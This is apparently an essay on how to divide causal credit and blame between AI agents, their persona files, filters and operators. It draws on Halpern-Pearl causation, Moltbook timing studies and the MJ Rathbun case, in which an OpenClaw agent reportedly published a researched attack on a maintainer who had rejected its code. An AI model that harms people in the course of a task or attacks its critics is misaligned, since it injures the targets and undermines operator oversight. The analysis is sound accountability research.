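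With an AI agent, unlike a patient, an experimenter can save the agent's files, run the test on a duplicate and discard it afterwards. The duplicate must have its own copies of everything inside the boundary, or the test will damage the original. It will also usually lack the original's account, contacts and incoming messages, some of which may themselves be supports. Unplanned events, such as Moltbook's shutdown, can stand in for experiments on the original, but a shutdown may remove several things at once and leave it unclear which one mattered.

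### Exact copies

If two agents have the same files, we can't tell from the files whether they are two independent individuals or one individual in two places. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, studies this problem in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. No measure of contents can distinguish two exact copies of a pattern, so Doubrovinski tells them apart by disturbing one and checking whether the other's future changes.

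He first shows that observing a system cannot replace disturbing it. In his example, each cell holds two bits. The first bits contain two copies of the same pattern, and the second bits are all 0. Under one rule, nothing ever changes. Under the other, the first bits stay where they are and the second bits move one cell to the right at every step. As long as the second bits are all 0, the two histories remain identical. But if somebody alters the second bits in the left-hand copy, the alteration stays put under the first rule and eventually reaches the right-hand copy under the second. The copies are therefore separate individuals only under the first rule. The persona files illustrated the same point, and this example extends it to patterns of any length.

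His other, less obvious result is that a complete record of which disturbances make some difference, and where, is not enough either. He compares a rule that passes each cell's contents along intact with a rule that first reduces them to a single bit. He chooses a pattern that survives this reduction, so the undisturbed histories match, and a disturbance makes some difference in the same places under both rules. But only the first rule preserves what the disturbance was. His definitions therefore measure how much information about a change is preserved. An earlier region "transmits" to a later one if, for at least three quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region, the change can be identified from the later one to within a few bits. The disturb-and-cut test should likewise record how much of the system comes back, not just whether something does, because a harness may restore only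 a one-line summary of the persona file.

Doubrovinski also offers an experimental counterpart of the Markov blanket. He defines a region as autonomous if changes inside it carry over fully to some later region, while changes to a collar of cells around it have almost no effect there. He calculated the leakage for a rule under which each cell becomes 1 when an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. He used a square region of 16 cells, one bit each, with a collar two cells wide. After 8 steps, nothing had leaked in from the collar. After 10 steps the leak was 16 bits, the most the later region could hold, and after 16 steps it was zero again. Checking only at steps 8 and 16 would therefore have missed the leak.

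Under this rule, every region of the same shape has the same figures, so autonomy does not distinguish any of them from the others. Doubrovinski concludes that a useful example needs a membrane, but finds that the simple ways of adding one fail. If the membrane is built into the rule, the separation between regions is stipulated, which leaves nothing to discover. If it consists of ordinary cell contents, a random disturbance almost always breaks it. The example needs a membrane that can break and then be repaired, like a living cell's. He leaves constructing one as an open problem.

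According to the paper's declaration, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text, under Doubrovinski's direction. The two-bit cell example is short enough to check by hand, and it holds. Other mathematicians need to check the longer theorems before anyone relies heavily on them.

Even where the method separates two copies, it does not show what made them. Under the odd-neighbours rule, any square pattern splits into four causally separate individuals, which at certain later steps are exact copies of the original. This happens whatever the pattern contains, so it would be odd to credit the pattern with reproducing itself. Doubrovinski says that deciding whether the parent or the rule produced the copies would take experiments on the parent's internal structure. Similarly, if an agent appears to have copied itself but the harness would have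 duplicated any folder in that place, the harness did the copying, however independently the two agents behave afterwards.

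## Dividing outcomes among a system and its supports

Knowing which supports an agent depends on does not show how much any of them contributed to a particular post. The obvious test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is to ask whether the outcome would have changed without a given factor. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, trace the idea to David Hume and think it may be the most common test of causation in injury cases.

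The but-for test fails when there is a backup. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. The forest would have burned without the first match and also without the second, so by the test neither caused the fire. The same is true of Monday's good behaviour if the filter was on and the operator was ready to use the veto, because one of them would have stopped the attack if the agent hadn't refused.

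### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl propose a fix. They study actual causation, which is about whether one particular event caused another, rather than whether events of that kind tend to. Their models consist of variables and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. Relative to such a model, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

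- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables, possibly contrary to fact, under which the outcome depends on X. With X as it really was, the outcome must still occur under that setting, even if we put any of the steps between X and the outcome back to what they actually were.
- X includes nothing superfluous, which rules out "dropping a match and sneezing" as a cause of the fire.

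Each arsonist now counts as a cause, because the fire depends on either match once we imagine the other absent. The second half of the middle condition keeps the definition from counting too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without Suzy's throw, the shattering would depend on Billy's. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives even though Billy threw, so his throw is not a cause.

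Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no verdict into a number. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters scores 1.

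### Tuesday's attack

Suppose that on Tuesday the model drafts the attack, the filter is off and the operator does not veto the draft. Changing any one of these three conditions would have kept the post off the site, so k is 0 and each has a score of 1.

The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares, and they don't show that the operator's failure to veto carries a third of the responsibility. They also don't measure the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100, when the porch can bear only 999. They say that each scores 1/2, but this looks like a slip, since removing either load alone would have prevented the collapse and their definition therefore gives each person 1. They also propose weighting the variables so that the larger load counts for more, but that doesn't help here, because the collapse depends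 on each load with nothing else changed.

Other methods do produce shares. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, in which a factor's share is the fraction of all possible orderings in which adding that factor settles the outcome. Tuesday's three factors get 1/3 each. But three safeguards, any of which would have been enough alone, also get 1/3 each. The Shapley value therefore doesn't distinguish an outcome that needed all three factors from one that needed only one of them, while Chockler and Halpern's scores can.

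### Monday's restraint, modelled twice

The simplest model of Monday has three safeguards: the agent's refusal, the filter and the operator's readiness to veto. No attack appears if at least one is in place. The refusal makes the difference only if we suppose that both of the others are absent, so k is 2 and the refusal scores 1/3, as do the other two safeguards.

A finer model adds variables for whether the filter actually blocks a draft and whether the operator actually vetoes one. The filter can block only a draft that reaches it, and the operator can veto only a draft that the filter has passed. On Monday the agent wrote no attack, so neither happened. If we hold those two facts fixed, changing the refusal alone makes the attack appear, so the refusal scores 1. The filter scores 0 for the same reason as Billy. It would matter if there were no refusal and no veto, but once we restore the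 fact that it blocked nothing, the attack gets through even with the filter on. The operator's readiness scores 0 for the same reason.

Both calculations follow the published definition, but the score of 1 relies on imagining that an attack gets past a filter that is switched on and an operator who is ready. Chockler and Halpern let a modeller exclude unreasonable settings, such as one in which a perfect thrower misses the bottle. If the filter and the operator really would catch every attack, we should exclude this setting too. We then have to imagine the filter off and the operator unavailable, which makes k equal to 2 again.

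| Model of Monday | Refusal | Filter | Operator's readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sufficient safeguards | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Filter and veto act only on drafts, and could both miss one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter and veto act only on drafts, and never miss one | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the safeguards reduce the refusal's score by two-thirds but receive none of that share. The agent's score depends on how reliable its backups were, even though they did nothing. The middle row is usually more realistic than the last, because real filters miss things and operators fall asleep.

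The result also depends on the definition used. Chockler and Halpern's companion paper with Kupferman, *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, counts every variable that has to be held in place, whether or not its value changes. That formula gives the refusal 1/3 even in the middle row. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under that definition, the refusal is part of a cause consisting of all three safeguards in the simplest model, but a cause by itself in the finer model. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that one definition is right, and thinks the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

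(The calculation itself is easy with five variables but soon becomes impractical with hundreds. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which uses a similar measure to explain failures in machines that software controls, approximates it by random sampling.)

### Which model is better

Monday's events are the same in every row of the table, so the credit depends on how finely we model the process. Halpern and Pearl call this kind of dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug", because people who argue about causes in court often disagree about which description of the case is better. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the choice of model is only partly subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and experiments can in principle test them. The choice of variables also needs a justification that an opponent could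 attack.

One justification comes from *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014), which treats a model as too coarse if it fits a second story equally well and we would judge the causes in that story differently. The simplest model of Monday is too coarse because it also fits a day on which the operator had disabled the posting tool, the platform had suspended the account and the agent refused as well. All three restraints were in force on that day, so treating them alike seems fair. On Monday, however, no attack reached the filter. The finer model includes this difference, and an investigator could confirm it from the filter's logs, so the finer model better explains what kept the attack off the site.

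Someone could add more variables, perhaps to restore the filter's credit. Halpern shows that adding variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely, even if the additions preserve every relation among the original variables. But this requires the new variables to take abnormal values. Under suitable assumptions about what is normal, extra detail can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't turn it back into a cause.

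The simplest model is still useful to an operator considering removing the filter. As Chockler and Halpern point out, low scores indicate redundancy. If each safeguard scores 1/3, the good outcome would survive the failure of any two. The operator needs to know this, even though the filter did nothing on Monday.

### What counts as normal

Tuesday's post depended on many factors besides the filter, including the hosting company's electricity. People rarely call the electricity a cause, because it is normally on. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, builds this into the definition of causation by considering only imagined situations at least as normal as what happened. "Normal" can refer to frequency, convention or morality. The rule also helps capture a legal doctrine about deliberate interference. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in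 it, Anne is a cause of the fire, but she may cease to be one if Bob drops it out of malice. An operator who left the memory store unprotected could make a similar argument about the user who planted the false note.

However, the rule gives an odd result when applied strictly to Monday. If the agent almost always refuses such requests, a world in which it writes the attack is less normal than what happened. Under the rule, we cannot consider that world, so the refusal does not count as a cause of the good outcome. A reliable agent would then get less causal credit for its restraint than an erratic one, so the rule cannot fully account for credit. Halpern admits that modellers have a lot of freedom in ranking worlds by normality, since a suitable ranking can defeat any causal claim. He thinks psychology and law can limit that freedom.

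### What the operator expected

Degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Degree of blame, Chockler and Halpern's other measure, is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they believed beforehand. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

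Suppose the operator turned off the filter on Monday night, planning to be asleep when any drafts arrived, and thought there was a 5% chance of an attack that the filter would have caught. The operator's degree of blame for turning it off is

(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0) = 0.05

If unread logs showed that the model drafted such attacks on four nights out of ten, an operator who had done the job properly would have put the chance at 40%, and the degree of blame would be 0.4. Once the attack has appeared and its causes are known, the degree of blame is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used all three standpoints (what the person believed, should have believed and believed afterwards). In this example, the choice of standpoint can change the degree of blame twentyfold.

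The same calculation for the agent needs probabilities to stand in for its beliefs. One could use the probabilities that the text in its prompt supported. If the prompt contained the planted note about a mock feud, the chance of harming an unwilling stranger would have been small given that text, and so would the agent's degree of blame. This method doesn't require settling whether the agent literally believes anything, but the result depends on what the harness loaded.

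### Thirteen agents over a week

A single post is weak evidence about how an agent usually behaves. To find out what shapes its general conduct, researchers can vary its supports and compare many posts. Wilson and colleagues did this with their thirteen agents on Moltbook. One agent had default settings, four had different persona files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules (the experiment's guardrail text). The rules told an agent either to act freely or to be cautious, and either to keep a memory or to treat every session as a fresh start. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions.

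| What varied | Average words per post | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Persona file | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

The persona files had the largest effect on disagreement, as they did on length, while the rules produced the widest spread in the number of communities. Two of the four models stayed in a single community while the default agent posted in eight, so the choice of model also seems to have had a considerable effect on the number of communities, although Wilson and colleagues say it had little.

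These figures compare particular pieces of text and particular models, so they are weaker evidence about persona files or rules in general. One agent was told in its persona file that a precise sentence beats a paragraph, and another that explaining is never done until it has checked that the reader understands, so it is no surprise that their posts differed in length. The messages that woke the agents also differed. Persona agents were told to act according to their personality, while model agents were told only to engage with the platform, so part of the persona effect may come from that reminder. There was only one agent per setting, so nobody knows how much two identical agents would have differed. The instructions to be cautious were only text, so the experiment provides little evidence about filters or permissions that a model can't ignore.

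Even a well-measured average does not show what caused a particular post. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour then catches one, there is a one-in-three chance that the spray made the difference, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. The same reasoning would attribute about two-thirds of the most argumentative agent's disagreements to its persona file, since the rate was 32.7 with that file and 10.8 with the default. But this assumes that the file never prevented a disagreement that would have appeared without it, which seems unlikely because the file can influence every sentence the agent writes.

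### When causes interact

The four agents with different operating rules illustrate a deeper problem. They posted in the following numbers of communities:

| | Keeps a memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | 8 | 5 |
| Acts cautiously | 4 | 11 |

Replacing the free agent that has a memory with the cautious one that has none adds three communities. If we make the agent cautious first, caution accounts for a drop of four and losing the memory for a rise of seven. If we remove the memory first, losing it accounts for a drop of three and caution for a rise of six. So whether caution lowers or raises the number depends only on which change we make first.

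Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, attributes a rise of one to caution and a rise of two to the loss of memory. These add up to three, but neither is the effect of any single change in the table. The average is a fair way to split a difference when it has to be split, as when two firms share a bill, but it doesn't measure what caution does to agents. The numbers in this table may be largely due to chance, but any real interaction raises the same difficulty, for instance when a new harness improves one model's test score and not another's.

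It is better to ask what one change would do while everything else stays the same. Making an agent cautious was associated with four fewer communities if the agent kept a memory, and with six more if it didn't. Both answers can be correct, and an operator about to edit the rules needs only the one that applies to their agent. If two causes don't interact, their order makes no difference and we can add their separate effects.

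### Whether a cause can deserve blame

The filter's score of 1 for Tuesday applies to the fact that it was off and doesn't imply that the filter was to blame. If the operator switched it off and then went to bed, the operator caused two of Tuesday's three factors, but only one if an outage at another company took the filter down. The scores are the same in both cases because they apply to events rather than to the people who caused them.

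Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out intentions and the other actions that someone could have taken, both of which they consider necessary for moral judgement. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. Likewise, a score of 0 for Monday's filter does not settle whether a standby intervener affects the responsibility of the one who acts, which moral philosophers discuss separately. In one of Halpern's examples, a forest is so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. The lightning and the arsonist each score 1.

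## Telling an agent's conduct from its operator's: Moltbook and the MJ Rathbun case

In the story of the discussion-site agent, we know who edited the persona file and when the operator went to bed. Outsiders seldom know such things about a real agent. They see what an account posted and when, and have to infer whether a person told it what to write. Early in 2026 people began arguing about this in public, first over Moltbook, a site of agents, and then over a single agent that had attacked a programmer.

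### Moltbook

Moltbook looks much like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. An owner installs the site's instructions in an agent, usually one running in OpenClaw, and confirms ownership by email and a post on X. The agent then visits the site on a timer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posted that they were conscious. Others founded a religion about crustaceans, called Crustafarianism, or declared humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

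A post declaring humanity obsolete is worrying if a model produced it from an ordinary persona file and the site's general instructions, because other agents on the same model might do the same. If the owner had typed "write a manifesto against humans", the post would mostly reflect on the owner, but the screenshots didn't show which had happened.

There were good reasons for suspicion, several of which Li recounts. The security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, which listed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system let a person post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. These findings concern particular posts or what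 people could have done, whereas Li wanted to know how much human prompting there had been across the site.

### Reading the gaps between posts

Moltbook's instructions at first told agents to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent whose owner keeps stepping in should post at odd times. To measure evenness, Li used the coefficient of variation:

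coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between an agent's posts typically stray from their mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which puts an agent that posts hourly and one that posts daily on the same scale. Gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give a coefficient above 1. Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation, one above 1 as a sign of human influence, and anything between as unclear. Li left comments out of the calculation because an agent often comments in reaction to somebody else.

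The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had the five or more posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% were in between.

The 54.8% figure represents 5,387 authors, just under a tenth of all the agents in the data, and nobody knows what the 46,094 unscored agents would have scored. The figure is also a share of authors, and the irregular authors' share of posts could be quite different, because regular authors posted about twice as often as irregular ones, with medians of 11.3 and 5.0 posts a day.

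### Irregular agents without a human at the keyboard

A coefficient above 1 shows only that the gaps between posts were uneven. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists ordinary reasons why an automated agent might post unevenly. A mention can wake it early, the site can limit its requests so that it has to retry, the laptop it runs on can go to sleep, or its owner can run out of credit. An agent can also wake on time and decide to post nothing. One of the cautious agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook had explicit rules to do nothing when in doubt and not to start a thread without something substantive to say. Obeying those rules would make its posts irregular even if nobody prompted it.

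Events on the site could also make an agent that posts on a regular schedule look human. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except that an outage leaves one 44-hour gap before it resumes its schedule. With 24 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, the mean is 5.6 hours and the standard deviation about 7.8, so the coefficient of variation is 1.4. Moltbook had such an outage in the middle of the study. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second, but doesn't mention removing this one.

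An agent that joined after the outage could be misclassified for a different reason. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compares archived copies of the site's instructions and finds that the check-in interval changed from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February. An agent with two days of exact four-hour gaps followed by five days of exact half-hour gaps would have a coefficient of about 1.1, which again counts as human influence.

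Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured timing, using a larger collection that covered 40 days. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end, 99 were irregular. Yet these agents typically left less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person to have typed them. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments and set the threshold for irregularity at 0.7. Still, the results show that software often works in bursts followed by long pauses, so uneven timing is weak evidence of a person.

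### Regular agents with a human behind them

Regular timing is better evidence, but it shows only that software sent the posts. Lewis argues that no person is likely to post on the exact half-hour, day and night, for a week, which seems right. But 10a Labs (2026) point out in *When Agents Talk* that people can get past the site's test for agents and post by script. They also found two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts within minutes. Li concedes that an operator could also schedule prompts at regular intervals.

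Four accounts in Li's data wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on one day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the second usually followed within seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, but admits that there could have been several operators because the comments varied more than ordinary users' did. In either case, the accounts were automated and apparently under human control.

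The timer also doesn't show who wrote the persona file. If an owner writes "you despise humans and say so" into the file and leaves the agent alone for a month, the posts will arrive on schedule and the method will classify them as autonomous. 10a Labs stresses that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, manner and posting habits, and it calls the result "delegated agency". That term describes many Moltbook agents better than either of Li's labels, although agents can edit these files too.

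### Other signals and the shutdown

Li looked for independent signs of human involvement. If owners were prompting the irregular accounts, one might expect those accounts to carry more advertising or to belong to throwaway profiles on X. Neither sign was significantly associated with timing, and both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a different side of human involvement, but the result fits equally well with the view that timing captures little of it. Li did find that irregular authors' posts gathered in clusters of spam. One cluster consisted of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", which a script could also easily have produced.

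The method therefore depends mainly on the shutdown. Li says the site was offline for 44 hours after the security breach, though the start and end times in the methods section give 68. When it reopened on 3 February, nobody's old login keys worked. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first, as the theory predicts.

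However, every agent needed a person to log it back in, including those that had been running untouched on a timer. A quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, but an attentive owner may still leave the writing to the agent. The shutdown could also have produced part of the result. Authors who posted both before and after it have a very long gap in their records, which raises their coefficients, while authors who joined afterwards have no such gap. If the first accounts to return were mostly old ones, the gap alone would make them look irregular.

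The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The overall irregular share is 36.9% in this comparison and 54.8% elsewhere. Another passage reports that nearly half the authors active from 3 to 6 February were regular, and attributes this to timer-driven agents resuming before human operators did. This contradicts the claim that human-operated agents came back first. Li notes that the study took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

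### Where the viral posts came from

Li then took six themes that had made headlines, traced each to its earliest appearance on the site, and compared how common it was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
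| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Stories about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly regular author, which Li regards as the study's most important finding. But Li could measure timing for only four of the authors who began them, and only 15% of all classifiable authors were regular. Even if timing were unrelated to who began the six, there would be about an even chance that none of those four was regular.

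The verdict on hostility to humans depends entirely on how steeply the theme declined after the shutdown. Li assumes that a theme which fades after a shutdown needed people to keep it going. Yet stories about "my human" also fell nearly fourfold, and Li attributes those stories to the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The mix of agents changed as well. Casual social posts fell by 60% after the restart and technical ones rose by a third, so some themes may have faded because the agents that posted more socially did not return.

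The consciousness verdict looks doubtful for another reason. Li's earliest example is a post from 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li finds too sophisticated for an untrained system and consistent with careful human writing. An agent called Dominus probably posted it, since Lewis cites a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. This shows that an irregular account could be running automatically, but not who had the idea for the post, since software can send text that a person ordered or prepared.

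Dominus also posted that its owner often says "you decide" when it asks for direction, and that they update its memory files together. If that is true, its posts are partly the owner's doing, even when the owner is away.

### What later studies add

The best support for Li's general conclusion comes from a different use of timing. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports Zhang and colleagues' finding that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people trigger much of it. However, agents running on laptops that are on only in the daytime would produce the same peak.

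Zerhoudi and colleagues examined what happened when the site's own instructions changed. In a redesign around 1 March, a new line told agents not to post just because it had been a while, and daily posts fell by 48%. This is a before-and-after comparison with only a few days of data after the change, but it is closer to an experiment than anything timing can offer, because somebody altered a support and the behaviour moved. It also adds the platform to the list of candidates. A post can be neither the owner's idea nor much of a reflection on the agent if thousands of agents had just read the same suggestion. (Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and mere guidance does not. But this line was itself only text. What seems to have mattered is that it stood in the checklist that agents run through at each visit.)

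None of these studies has the data Li says is missing, a set of posts known to be either prompted or unprompted. Researchers could start collecting it by asking owners. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed Moltbook users, asking them to describe the last few times their agents posted and whether they had changed how they instruct them. Owners may forget or flatter themselves, but interviewers can ask about instructions directly instead of inferring them from the time between posts.

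### The MJ Rathbun case

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that looked for bugs in scientific software and offered fixes. In February 2026 it proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent's account then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name, and later an apology. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog. The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent.

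The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. Their statement, which The Shamblog quotes at length, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source science. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to check messages, find projects and submit code. They had also told it to keep a blog, so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages.

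By this account, the operator supervised the agent only lightly. They sent it notes such as "respond how you want", and when it reported a comment on its code, they replied "you respond, dont ask me". They say they didn't order the attack or read it before it appeared, and that when the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

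Nobody has verified the operator's story, and one sentence in it, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts the rest if taken literally. That sentence comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) has the same wording. The database sensibly titles the case as one in which the agent "allegedly" published the post.

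The operator also released what they said was the agent's persona file. OpenClaw's template opens with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot but is becoming someone. This version instead included the lines "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Its instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not stand down or be intimidated by "humans or AI". They also included not being an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anybody and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

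### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

His evidence for autonomy begins with the activity record on GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The proposed change, the attack and the apology all fell within those 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. This is the sounder half of Li's reasoning, which treats steady activity as a sign of software. (Shambaugh also tried plotting activity by time of day, but decided that the plot mostly showed when American users were awake, because the agent was often responding to them. The business-hours peak on Moltbook may have a similar explanation.)

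He adds that the attack combined wide research with obvious factual errors and appeared faster than a person could have written it. Its style was typical of AI text, whereas the operator's statement was rambling and had spelling mistakes. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trolling. The post stayed up even after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the account.

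Much of this evidence suggests that no human wrote the post, but it doesn't count against a human having ordered it. If the operator had typed "write a post exposing this man", the agent would have produced the same research, errors and style at the same speed, and could have gone on working through the night. Only four items help to distinguish an autonomous attack from an ordered one: the apology, the absence of further attacks, the neglected account and the operator's denial. The first three are suggestive, but the operator had an obvious interest in denying involvement. Shambaugh's odds of nearly four to one that the agent acted autonomously rather than under direction are therefore a reasonable personal judgement, but the 59-hour record supports them less than it seems to.

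As evidence that the operator directed the attack, Shambaugh points out that the operator is anonymous, waited six days and gave a half-hearted apology, which The Decoder quotes as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The statement and the persona file could both be inventions. The operator could have sent the agent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and the only public logs are of its activity on GitHub. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral. The chance to profit from it would have given an operator a reason to stage the attack, though Shambaugh thinks strangers are more likely to have launched it.

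The case that a human posed as the agent is weak. Shambaugh notes that no agent was known to have done such a thing before, and cites Li's study as showing that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. But Li's figure is the share of frequent posters with irregular timing, so it doesn't measure how often people impersonate agents, on Moltbook or anywhere else.

### Who wrote the combative lines

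Shambaugh considers two versions of the autonomous explanation. The operator may have written the persona file mostly as it stands, or the agent may have edited it over time, as OpenClaw's template includes an invitation to do, until it became combative. He suspects that the operator supplied several lines, the agent added and changed others, and the operator supervised the agent loosely.

Many lines in the file read like AI text, but others sound human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and the line on free speech, which misspells "amendment". The operator claimed not to know when the free-speech line or "Don't stand down" was added or changed. This is slightly harder to believe of the free-speech line, since its misspelling is one of the most human-looking errors in the file. But a model adding to a badly spelled file might copy its style, and an operator might forget a line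 typed weeks earlier. The operator also said that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas.

The agent's own statements don't help separate its conduct from its operator's. In one comment it mentioned guidance from its operator, but also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance. In a post about its persona file it wrote: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." An agent that reads its file anew each session can't tell who wrote it unless someone has left a note saying so.

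The two versions hardly differ in how they explain the attack itself. The harness loaded the same words, the model read them along with news of the rejection, and the attack followed. If "Don't stand down" made a difference, it did so regardless of who had typed it. The versions differ in how they explain the line's presence in the file. If the operator wrote it, the explanation is one person's choice. If the agent added it, the explanation includes the template, the models that made the edits and whatever the agent had been reading. Chance also plays a larger part in that case, because slightly different events that month might have produced a milder file.

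Blame depends much more on which version is true. If the operator wrote those lines, they gave an agent with its own blog an inflated idea of itself and an order not to back down, and then told it to respond without asking. Shambaugh calls the outcome predictable, even if unintended, and attributes it to negligence or apathy. That seems fair if the outcome is taken to be some sort of ugly outburst. It is a harsher judgement if the outcome is taken to be a researched attack on a named person, since Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier case.

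If the agent added the lines, the operator's fault was leaving the file open to edits and failing to read it, which is normally a lesser fault than writing them. But the file included an instruction to tell the user about any change, and an operator who ignored such notices would be almost as much to blame as one who wrote the lines. The attack would also reflect more on the agent, or on the models behind it, because it would express a character that the agent had helped to make. If the operator ordered the attack, the operator would be the main person to blame, although obeying the order would also reflect badly on the model.

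The operator's answerability changes least. In all of Shambaugh's scenarios, somebody controlled the account and could have taken the post down, stopped the agent and contacted him. The six further days of running are also the operator's own conduct. On their own account they knew by then that people were angry, and they sent one short message. We can judge that without knowing who wrote a word of the persona file. (What the law would require of them is a separate matter.)

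Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter much, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That may be true for the next victim, but ordering an attack and neglecting to read a text file are different faults, and preventing them requires different measures.

### Which records would settle it

While the operator was still unknown, Shambaugh asked for the history of the persona file. He also asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not that their story was true. The file's history would help show who wrote the combative lines, but investigators would need other records to rule out an order from the operator.

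| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the persona file | When each line arrived, and whether that was before the attack | Who made the change, unless the history also names the program or login |
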